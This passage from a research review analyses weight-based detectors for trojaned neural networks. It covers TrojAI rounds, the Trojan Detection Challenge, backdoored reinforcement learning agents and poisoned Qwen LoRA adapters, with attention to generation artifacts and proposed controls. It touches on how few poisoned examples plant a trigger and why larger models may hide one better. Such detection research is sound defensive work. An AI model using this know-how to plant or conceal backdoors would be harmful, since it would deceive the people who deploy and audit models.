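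The exception was object detection in February 2023, where all seven versions of the method scored between 0.51 and 0.56. With 192 test models, those scores are hard to distinguish from guessing. A form of trigger inversion reached 0.93. Huster and colleagues attribute the low scores to differences in distribution and triggers between the labeled and test models. The models' greater spare capacity could also have hidden the trojans.

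The unsorted method's cross-entropy was 1.14, far worse than guessing, so the classifier was often confident and wrong. If it had found no pattern in the labeled models, the penalty should have kept its predictions near 0.5. It probably found a pattern that didn't hold for the test models. The two sets may differ, or the classifier may have overfitted the 40 or so labeled models per design.

In some rounds, hand-designed features do about as well as the raw weights or better. ICSI's statistics scored close to the raw weights on question answering (0.95) and the July reinforcement learning round (0.99). They outscored the raw weights on the August reinforcement learning round (0.95 against 0.89) and on object detection in February 2023 (0.75 against 0.52). The February models' weights therefore did contain some information that carried over to the test set, and summaries of each layer preserved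 it better than individual weights did.

SRI's histograms scored 0.68 on the September 2022 image classifiers. The simplest sorted version of Huster and colleagues' method, without subtraction or normalization, uses much the same information and scored 0.93. This version keeps exact values and treats each layer separately, which fits Reese and colleagues' explanations for SRI's low scores.

### When sorting helps and when it hurts

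Networks trained from random weights have their neurons in an arbitrary order, so the method flattens each tensor into a list and sorts the list from smallest to largest. A feature is then, for example, "the 500th largest weight in the third layer" instead of "the weight from neuron 12 to neuron 57".

Reordering the neurons leaves the sorted list of weights unchanged, but so do many other rearrangements. The earlier matrix A, with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), has the sorted list 0, 3, 4, 5. The matrix with rows (5, 0) and (3, 4) has the same list, although its largest singular value is 6.32 instead of 6.71. The sorted list is enough to compute a layer's mean, extremes, histogram and Frobenius norm, but not its spectrum. Huster and colleagues also tried features based on singular vectors, and tried matching neurons across models before comparing them, but neither reliably beat sorting.

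They tested sorting on models from the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, a public competition separate from TrojAI, and on the TrojAI image classifiers of September 2022. The challenge provided 250 labeled networks for each of four image datasets. The table gives the AUCs:

| Models | Starting weights | Unsorted | Sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge, handwritten digits (MNIST) | Random | 0.54 | 0.87 |
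| Challenge, CIFAR-10 | Random | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Challenge, CIFAR-100 | Random | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Challenge, German traffic signs (GTSRB) | Random | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| TrojAI, MobileNet | Pretrained | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| TrojAI, ResNet | Pretrained | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| TrojAI, vision transformer | Pretrained | 0.98 | 0.81 |

On the challenge's digit and traffic-sign networks, the classifier did no better than guessing without sorting. Sorting improved it greatly, which means that the trojaned networks contained a different mix of weight values, regardless of which neurons the weights belonged to. A few unusually large weights in one layer would produce such a difference, and hand-designed statistics can detect this kind of signal too.

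If a detector performs worse after the weights are sorted, it was using information about which weights had changed, not just how much. In the TrojAI ResNets, weights at specific positions distinguished the trojaned models from the clean ones. Those positions have a consistent meaning only among models descended from the same starting model, so a detector that relies on them would have to be retrained for a different starting model.

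The size of this loss is uncertain, however, because the two tables conflict. In the leaderboard results, the sorted and unsorted methods both scored 0.99 on the September 2022 round as a whole. In the other table, the sorted method has AUCs of 0.94, 0.80 and 0.81 on three designs with equal numbers of models. Its combined AUC could then be at most 0.95, even if it ranked every pair of models with different designs correctly. The figures must come from different test models or from classifiers trained differently.

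Question answering gives independent evidence that sorting destroys useful information in some fine-tuned models. In that round, sorting lowered the score from 0.97 to 0.81 when each tensor was normalized separately. A sorted version that normalized each model as a whole scored 0.95, so the loss can be small. The benefit of sorting is much clearer for models trained from random weights.

*The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) reports that trojans trained to resist detection could defeat existing detectors and still be detected almost perfectly by new ones. Exness, one of the winning teams, trained simple classifiers on simple summary statistics of each layer. This worked well on three of the four datasets, including the digits, and the team's full entry had an AUC of 0.9998. Hand-designed features were therefore at least as good as sorted weights on these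 networks.

Mazeika and colleagues made each trojaned network in the challenge by training a clean one further, but they describe no matching extra training for the clean group. Extra training could itself change the distribution of weight values, so some of the signal may be an artifact of how the networks were made. Comparing the trojaned networks with clean networks trained further on clean images would show how much of the signal remains.

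### Good scores without a shared start

An unsorted classifier scored 1.00 on the CIFAR-100 networks and on the July 2023 reinforcement learning models, even though random starting weights should scramble the neuron positions. The signal in these cases must affect many positions in the same way, for instance by raising most of the values in a normalization layer, rather than depend on one particular neuron.

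The reinforcement learning models suggest two possible causes. In *Backdoors in DRL*, Ashcraft, Staley and colleagues (2025) trained 119 trojaned and 119 clean agents in two network designs to play LavaWorld. In this game, the agent must cross a small grid to a green square while avoiding lava. A trojaned agent walks into the lava when the trigger appears. These are probably the labeled models from the July 2023 round, which also number 238.

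One cause could be the trigger. The agent sees the grid as small whole numbers that encode the type, state and color of each square. The trigger either adds a number between 20 and 200 to every value or multiplies every value by a number between 10 and 24. A trojaned agent therefore has to handle much larger inputs than a clean one, which could affect most of the weights in its first layer. This would be a real effect of the trojan, but the trojan is unusually crude.

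The other possible cause is the length of training. Ashcraft and colleagues paused every 100,000 observations to test each agent on 100 games. They stopped training most clean agents once they reached the goal in 98% of games. A trojaned agent had to pass this test and walk into the lava in more than 95% of games with the trigger. Trojaned agents probably trained for longer on average, because they had two conditions to meet and only eight of their ten parallel games were clean. They also earned slightly more reward in clean games (0.92 against 0.91 in one design and 0.91 against 0.90 in the other), as expected after longer training.

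Either cause could give a detector an AUC of 1.00. One could separate the two causes by training clean agents for as long as the trojaned ones and checking whether the detector flags the clean agents.

### Detecting a trigger of a different kind

A detector trained on labeled models will often have to detect trojans whose triggers differ from those in its training models. Huster and colleagues tested this case with 400 small networks that classify Fashion MNIST clothing images. They trained all the networks from random weights, using either a three-layer fully connected design or a five-layer convolutional one. One trigger was a checkerboard that changes the image only slightly in total, and the other was a watermark that changes no single pixel by much. Both worked on every triggered image, and the trojaned networks were as accurate on clean images as the clean networks.

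With sorting, 20 labeled models were enough for an AUC above 0.95 on both designs. Without sorting, the results were poor, especially for the convolutional network. The transfer test then trained the detector on trojans with one trigger and tested it on trojans with the other, using different clean models each time:

| Design | Trigger in training | Trigger in testing | Unsorted | Sorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
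| Fully connected | Watermark | Checkerboard | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| Fully connected | Checkerboard | Watermark | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Convolutional | Watermark | Checkerboard | 0.45 | 0.97 |
| Convolutional | Checkerboard | Watermark | 0.47 | 0.99 |

The sorted detector transferred well in three of the four cases. Since the two triggers look very different, it must have learned something about the weights that both kinds of trojaned network share, rather than the appearance of one trigger.

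That common factor might be the number of training images rather than the trojan. Poisoning with either trigger may have given the trojaned networks more images than the clean ones, and a detector that responded to this difference would transfer just as well. The equal accuracy on clean images is some evidence against this, but networks can be equally accurate after different amounts of training.

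The test is also small. If the 400 models were split evenly between the two designs, each half of a transfer test had about 100 models. The same team trained all of them on one simple dataset and changed only the trigger. An unknown attacker's models would also differ in training data, training settings and the share of poisoned images. Transfer can be much worse, as in the poor result on object detection in February 2023, when both the triggers and the distribution of models changed.

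Few other weight-based detectors have been tested this way. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues calibrated and tested their detector on the same two kinds of trigger, so its perfect scores are not evidence that it would recognize a third kind.

### Model size

ICSI measured the effect of model size more directly than the competition rounds allow. It held the dataset and trigger type fixed, and its detector became less accurate as the models grew. But larger networks also gave the classifier more features to overfit, and network design may have contributed. Reese and colleagues suggest that a trojan may leave clearer signs in a ResNet than in a VGG network. VGG networks usually have far more weights, so a comparison that mixes the two could make an effect of design look like an effect of size. The row-sum test, which has the same number of features at every depth, showed no steady decline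 in accuracy within the ResNet family.

Huster and colleagues offer further evidence from the January 2022 round, which combined three text tasks with three language models and had only about 23 labeled models for each of the nine combinations. To find out whether this shortage was the problem, they added the round's test models to the training set, roughly quadrupling it, and tested on the holdout models. All nine classifiers then had AUCs of at least 0.6, averaging 0.77. On question answering, the detector did better on Electra and DistilBERT than on the more complex RoBERTa.

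Huster and colleagues take this as support for the idea that spare capacity hides a trojan. But the three language models also differ in design and pretraining, so size is only one possible reason. Size looks less important given the later question-answering round, where the method scored 0.97 with only about 40 labeled models per design, less than half as many as in the enlarged January set. Something other than size or the number of labeled models must have made the later trojans easier to find, perhaps the way the round's makers planted them or chose which models to keep.

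Lelle's comparison of Qwen adapters avoids some of these problems because it uses the same task and two starting models from the same family. It also measures a single feature, whose AUC fell from 1.00 on the 1.5B model to 0.65 on the 7B model, so a growing list of features can't explain the drop.

The larger model also learned the trojan from fewer examples. With five poisoned examples, the trigger worked 58% of the time on the 7B model and never on the 1.5B model. The smaller model needed about 25 poisoned examples for a reliable trojan, and the larger one about 15. An attacker can therefore trojan a larger model with less disturbance to its training, which might leave a fainter trace. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because even five or ten poisoned examples made the 1.5B adapters stand out.

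Factors other than model size also matter. In a very small test on Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest of the three models, the same feature did little better than guessing. The feature may happen to work well on Qwen 1.5B, the model on which Lelle first found it.

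## What audits of the competition models reveal about generation artifacts

Many of the results so far could be partly due to differences in training rather than to trojans. The TrojAI evaluators recorded how they made each model and later used these records to study when the submitted detectors fail. Their results show which differences between models affect a detector, although they did not test for generation artifacts directly.

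### How training length can give away the label

In an invented example, clean models train for an average of 10 epochs (passes through the training data) and trojaned models for 14. Both groups' epoch counts are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 4. The difference between a random trojaned model and a random clean one then averages 4 epochs, with a standard deviation of 4√2, or about 5.7. The trojaned model has trained longer in 76% of such pairs, so the epoch count alone has an AUC of 0.76.

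A detector that reads only weights isn't given the epoch count, but weight statistics can track it. If a layer's norm correlates at 0.8 with the epoch count within each group, and the trojan doesn't affect the norm, the norm's AUC is 0.71. With a correlation of 0.5, the AUC is 0.64. A classifier that combined several such norms could approach an AUC of 0.76 but not exceed it.

Small leaks can add up, though. If the two groups also differed by one standard deviation in three other independent ways, such as learning rate, batch size and accuracy, a detector that used all four differences would have an AUC of 0.92. Many successful TrojAI entries scored no higher.

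### How NIST measured sensitivity

In the largest audit that Reese and colleagues report, NIST researchers looked for properties of a model that cause detectors to misclassify it. For most rounds, they selected detectors with a cross-entropy below 0.5 and an AUC of at least 0.85. For each detector, they trained a decision tree to predict from a model's recorded settings whether the detector would classify that model correctly. The settings included the number of epochs, learning rate, network design and trigger type.

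The audit measured the influence of each setting with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a result among its causes. Suppose a tree predicts that a detector will be right 80% of the time if no settings are known. The prediction falls to 70% for a model with long training, to 76% for one with a low learning rate, and to 60% for one with both. Long training lowers the prediction by 10 points if it is considered first and by 16 if it is considered second, so its Shapley value is the average, −13 points. The low learning rate lowers it by 4 or 10 points, so its Shapley value is −7. Together, the two values account for the full drop of 20 points.

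The researchers averaged the absolute Shapley values over all the models, which gives the size of a setting's effect but not its direction. To find the direction, they compared the detectors' actual accuracy above and below a cutoff.

### Training length and detection accuracy

Training length had its clearest effect in the object-detection round of August 2022, where the audit covered 70 detectors from ten teams. The number of epochs had the largest Shapley value of any setting, at about 14 percentage points. The detectors correctly classified 94% of the models trained for fewer than four epochs, but only 75% of the others.

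The real uncertainty in these percentages is probably larger than the published margins of error, which are about one point. The percentages come from about 10,000 decisions on just 144 test models, about 66 of which had trained for fewer than four epochs, and many of the detectors probably failed on the same models. Even if all 70 detectors had made identical mistakes, the gap would still be more than three standard errors.

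The effect was smaller in other rounds, and its direction varied:

| Round | Cutoff in epochs | Accuracy below the cutoff | Accuracy at or above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment classification, April 2021 | 94 | 89% | 81% |
| Mixed text tasks, January 2022 | 26 | 84% | 97% |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 4 | 94% | 75% |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 51 | 82% | 76% |
| Windows malware, August 2024 | 5 | 54% | 58% |

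The 97% figure is weak evidence because it covers only about three models. In the February 2021 image-classification round, detectors did worse on models that had needed few training epochs. In the May 2021 round, where the models picked out names in text, the number of epochs had almost no effect.

### Does this sensitivity come from an artifact?

Training length, or something associated with it, must have affected the detectors' answers, because the August 2022 gap is too large to be explained by a higher share of clean models among the briefly trained ones. Combining the audit's figures shows that the detectors were right about 87% of the clean models and 80% of the trojaned ones. Even if every model trained for fewer than four epochs had been clean, this difference would explain a gap of about 7 points, not 20.

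This is a reason to suspect an artifact, because if a detector's output depends on training length, any difference in length between the clean and trojaned groups can affect its score. But the audit doesn't show that the groups differed in length. Longer training might also make a real trojan harder to find, perhaps by changing so many other weights that the trojan makes up a smaller share of the total change. Or the cause might be the learning rate. The detectors classified 85% of models with higher learning rates correctly but only 68% of those with the lowest, and models with low learning rates often need to train for longer.

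A test like this can also miss a detector that relies entirely on an artifact. In the invented example, suppose a detector flags every model that has trained for more than 12 epochs. Since 69% of the models above this cutoff are trojaned and 69% of those below it are clean, the detector is 69% accurate on both sides, even though it wrongly flags every clean model above the cutoff.

The useful comparison is therefore between clean models trained for a short time and clean models trained for a long time. If false alarms rise with training length while missed trojans fall, the detector is using long training as a sign of a trojan. Reese and colleagues report accuracy by training length, but accuracy combines both kinds of error.

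One similar reported result concerns adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to fool it. Some of the model makers used this method, and in clean models the level of adversarial training was sometimes correlated with false alarms. This is direct evidence that some detectors responded to a training choice in models without a trojan, but that response would raise a competition score only if the clean and trojaned models had different levels of adversarial training.

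Researchers at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory also found a possible link between adversarial training and detection. They used Tetrad, a program that searches data for causal relationships, on the February 2021 image round and the April 2021 sentiment round. They included only trojaned models, so their result concerns missed trojans and not false alarms. They plotted the relationship for the image round, and the effect looked small. NIST's decision trees showed almost no sensitivity to the method of adversarial training in the April 2021 round, so the evidence for that round is mixed.

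Differences in training length can't explain every high score. In the PDF malware round of December 2022, the makers trained every final model for 30 iterations, and ICSI's weight statistics still detected trojans with an AUC of 0.99.

### Sensitivity to the trigger

A detector that responds to the trojan should detect some triggers more easily than others. This was true for the image classifiers of September 2022, where detectors did more than 20 points worse on trojaned models if none of the models' triggers was an Instagram filter. The detectors' signal must have depended at least partly on the trigger, or on how the network learned it.

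The question-answering round of August 2023 showed the opposite pattern. No trigger setting changed accuracy by more than about 2 percentage points, but accuracy varied more with training loss and model architecture. The detectors correctly classified 91% of models with a higher training loss and 78% of those with a lower one, and 94% of MobileBERT models and 74% of TinyRoBERTa models. Detectors that respond to training differences would produce this pattern, but so would detectors that find every type of trigger equally well.

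Detection rates also varied with the trojaned model's accuracy, but in opposite directions in two rounds. In February 2023, trojan detectors caught 91% of the trojaned object-detection models that performed worse on triggered images and 72% of those that performed better. In August 2022, they caught 75% of those that performed worse and 88% of those that performed better. Reese and colleagues suggest that the results conflict because one round's figures came from test images and the other's from validation images. Until someone explains the difference, neither result can reliably predict which trojans are easy to find.

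### Which of these detectors used weight features?

Most of these figures combine results from weight analysis, trigger inversion and other methods. NIST treated the detectors as black boxes, and teams documented their methods in the submitted files only in later rounds. For earlier rounds, team names are the best available guide to which methods were used, but an imperfect one because some teams submitted entries from several groups.

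ICSI's entries and many of Perspecta-IUB's probably used weight statistics, although the Indiana researchers also worked on trigger inversion. These two teams supplied 28 of the 70 detectors in the August 2022 audit. The gap between 94% and 75% therefore reflects other methods as well as weight features, and training length could affect weight-based detectors and the others to different degrees.

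Reese and colleagues give separate results for both teams on the September 2022 image classifiers:

| Team | Detectors | MobileNet | ResNet50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICSI | 18 | 77% | 88% | 83% |
| Perspecta-IUB | 16 | 67% | 95% | 77% |

When Reese and colleagues combined the results from all six teams, network design had little effect, but Perspecta-IUB's results differed by 28 points between ResNet50 and MobileNet. Combined results for training length could hide similar differences.

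The gap may exist because a trojan leaves a clearer mark in a ResNet, as Reese and colleagues suggest elsewhere, or because the makers had to change their training more to produce trojaned ResNets than trojaned MobileNets. Architecture alone can't reveal the label if each architecture has equal numbers of clean and trojaned models, but the size of an artifact can still differ between architectures.

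In the object-detection round of February 2023, none of ICSI's detectors met the audit's usual standard, so NIST lowered the threshold to include three of them, which had an average AUC of 0.72. Their accuracy depended on which collection the background images came from. The stronger detectors, from the team that included Purdue, showed no such sensitivity. Background images affect the weights whether or not a model has a trojan, so a weight-based detector can easily mistake a change of background for a trojan if it has few labeled models to learn from.

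### Flawed rounds

NIST wanted to find out what makes detection difficult, so it left rounds that teams had solved too quickly out of the audit. Those are the rounds where an artifact would be most likely, since leaked labels are one possible reason for a round to be unexpectedly easy.

The March 2021 sentiment round is the clearest case. Teams solved it immediately, even though some of the models labeled clean turned out to be poisoned. It is unclear how many models were mislabeled, so the round may have been easy because there were only a few, or because the detectors picked up something other than the poisoning.

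The July 2023 reinforcement learning round, in which several methods had perfect or nearly perfect AUCs, is also missing from the published sensitivity results. NIST analyzed the August 2023 reinforcement learning round, but the decision trees predicted the detectors' mistakes too poorly to support any conclusion.

Other known problems are smaller or less likely to reveal the label:

- Of the four Round 1 models that had a "poisoned" label but no trigger, two were in the training set and two in the test set, according to NIST. The holdout set was unaffected.
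- In the February 2021 image round, the makers did not control how often they added simulated fog and rain, and low values were much more common than high ones. They controlled both in September 2022.
- In the network-traffic round of February 2024, models could learn to recognize traffic by its addresses. The makers randomized the addresses in March 2024. The flaw made the models' own task easier, but there is no obvious reason why it would separate clean from trojaned models.

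### Selecting models by their success

The rules for including models can create an artifact even when every label is correct. According to NIST's *nlp-sentiment-classification-mar2021*, every model in that round classifies at least 80% of reviews correctly, and every trigger works at least 95% of the time, a requirement that applies only to trojaned models.

Suppose poisoning has no effect on the size of the weights, but networks whose weights change more during training tend to learn the trigger better. Suppose also that half of the trojaned models fail the trigger test, and that the size of the weight change and the strength of the trigger are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5. The trojaned models that pass will have larger weight changes, on average, than the clean ones. The size of the change alone will have an AUC of about 0.615, entirely because of the selection.

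The competition program left 28,235 models out of its rounds. Of these, 15,464 came from the March 2021 round, nearly six for each model the round included. NIST has since published the leftover models and explains that some were extras and others missed the thresholds for accuracy or attack success. Because the leftovers include both kinds, the number that failed the trigger test is unknown, and so is the size of any selection effect.

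### Testing detectors on other rounds

If a detector relies on an artifact of one round, it should do worse on a round made differently. NIST ran the detectors from three image-classification rounds (August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021) on the models from all three rounds and compared the detectors' cross-entropy.

Many detectors transferred poorly between rounds. Entries from ARM and the University of California San Diego did well on the December 2020 models, which the team had built them for, but poorly on the other two rounds. SRI's February 2021 entries also did well only on their own round. The team that included Purdue and Rutgers improved over time. Its August 2020 entries failed on the February 2021 models, but some of its February 2021 entries did well on both of those rounds and reasonably well on December 2020.

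The results are listed by team rather than by method, so they provide little evidence about weight features. Purdue's main method was trigger inversion. Fields and colleagues' row-sum test came from San Diego, but we can't blame the test for that team's results without knowing which method its entries used.

A detector can also fail to transfer for several reasons. It may have learned an artifact or a real sign of only one kind of trigger, or its probabilities may be badly calibrated for the new round, which cross-entropy penalizes. Successful transfer does not rule out an artifact either, because NIST made all three rounds and could have introduced the same one in each.

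NIST also compared training, test and holdout scores for the February 2021 round. Three early entries from the Purdue team did very well on the training models but poorly on the other two sets, a clear sign of overfitting. Test scores were not noticeably higher than holdout scores, so the teams do not seem to have tuned their detectors to the test set. However, this comparison does not rule out a generation artifact.

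The researchers tried to repeat the cross-round test with the September 2022 models, but the older detectors couldn't load them because PyTorch, the software library used to build the networks, had changed.

### Detecting trojans that barely work

Another kind of test used some of the leftover models. If a detector responds to a working trojan, its score should be lower when the trojan works poorly. Reese and colleagues report two such tests, one on question-answering models and one on large language models.

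To enter the August 2023 question-answering round, a trojaned model needed an F1 score above 0.75 on both ordinary and triggered questions. F1 measures how well a model's answers match the intended ones, which for triggered questions are the attacker's. The researchers took leftover models that had met the threshold on ordinary questions but not on triggered ones, where most scored between 0.1 and 0.4 and none scored above 0.6.

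They ran every detector submitted up to March 2024 on these models and measured how well it separated them from the round's original clean models. The median detector lost less than 0.05 AUC. Detectors with high original scores did not lose consistently more or less than the others, so poor detectors whose AUC had little room to fall do not alone explain the small median loss.

Reese and colleagues conclude that the detectors had not overfitted to highly successful trojans. If they are right, the detectors generalize to weak trojans, which leave much the same trace as strong ones. This would be useful because an attacker who can try the trigger many times may need it to work only occasionally.

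The detectors might instead respond to traces of poisoned training that remain when the network fails to learn the trojan, as Lelle's feature seemed to do with two LoRA adapters. Such a detector could still catch attackers, but it might also flag a harmless model trained on unusual or badly labeled data. No trigger setting mattered in this round, which fits either explanation.

The comparison could also favor the detectors because the weak trojaned models came from the leftovers, while the clean models came from the official test set. NIST warns that leftover models may be poorly trained, and slightly more of the weak models had low scores on ordinary questions, so a detector could have used this difference in quality to separate the two groups. Comparing the weak models with leftover clean models would be fairer.

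The second test used the language models of April 2024. To enter that round, a trojaned model needed an attack success rate above 95% for every trigger and a score above 38% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The researchers found 12 leftover models that met the MMLU requirement but had no trigger with a high enough success rate, and they ran each team's best detector on them. Four of these detectors had perfect AUCs on the original models, but their results on the weak trojans varied widely, and the worst was close to chance.

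The sample is very small. If six of the original 12 test models were clean, the AUC of a detector that guesses at random would have a standard error of about 0.15. The leading methods in that round also relied on memorized replies, so they would be expected to fail when the model hasn't learned the reply well. Their failure doesn't show whether a norm or singular value would still reveal the poisoning.

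The question-answering test includes detectors from ICSI but combines them with all the other methods, so the loss for weight features could be larger or smaller than the median.

### Controls that would separate the explanations

The simplest check is to use the records of a TrojAI round to train a classifier that predicts whether each model is trojaned from its training settings and accuracy, leaving out everything about the trigger. This requires no new competition models. An AUC well above 0.5 would show that the label leaks and roughly how much. A result near 0.5 would rule out large leaks through the recorded settings, but the label could still leak through anything the makers didn't record.

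A stronger test would give each trojaned model a clean twin with the same starting weights, settings, order of training images and number of training steps. The twin would differ only in what replaces the triggered images with false labels. Different replacements would test different explanations:

| What the clean twin gets instead | What a false alarm would suggest |
|---|---|
| The same triggered images with correct labels | The detector responds to unusual images |
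| Ordinary images of the target class | The detector responds to the number of images in each class |
| Images without a trigger but with random false labels | The detector responds to labeling errors |

The score would be the share of pairs in which the detector ranks the trojaned model above its twin. With 100 pairs, a detector that guesses would get more than 60 right only about 2% of the time. A detector that responds only to training length would do no better than guessing, because both twins were trained for the same length of time.

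Equal accuracy is harder to arrange than equal training length. Keeping only the pairs in which both models are equally accurate would be another form of selection, so it would be better to keep every pair, report both accuracies and check whether the detector also succeeds when the clean twin is the less accurate one. If the trojaned model in a pair falls below a threshold for attack success, the makers should remove both models. Otherwise the remaining trojaned models could have different settings from the clean ones.

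Fine-tuned models need another control. Some of the clean models should go through a second round of harmless fine-tuning, the same length as the round that planted the trojans. A few should also learn a harmless rule that links a phrase to a fixed response. If a detector flags the models that had only the extra fine-tuning, it is responding to the extra training. If it flags only the models that learned the rule, it is probably responding to the rule.

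Twin models from one laboratory could still share an unnoticed quirk of its software, so the last control is a test on models from a team that uses its own code, data and attack methods. That team has to supply both clean and trojaned models. If it supplied only the trojaned ones, a detector could succeed by recognizing who made each model, much as the detectors in the question-answering test could have recognized the leftovers.

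These experiments are practical for image classifiers. Reese and colleagues estimate that one of the simpler TrojAI models takes 5 to 10 hours to train on an A100 GPU, so 100 clean twins would take 500 to 1,000 hours. NIST also has code that generates new models for the September 2022 round from a list of chosen settings. Testing every combination of settings would be impossible, because the February 2021 round alone allowed about 900 million. The audit covered around 300 models.
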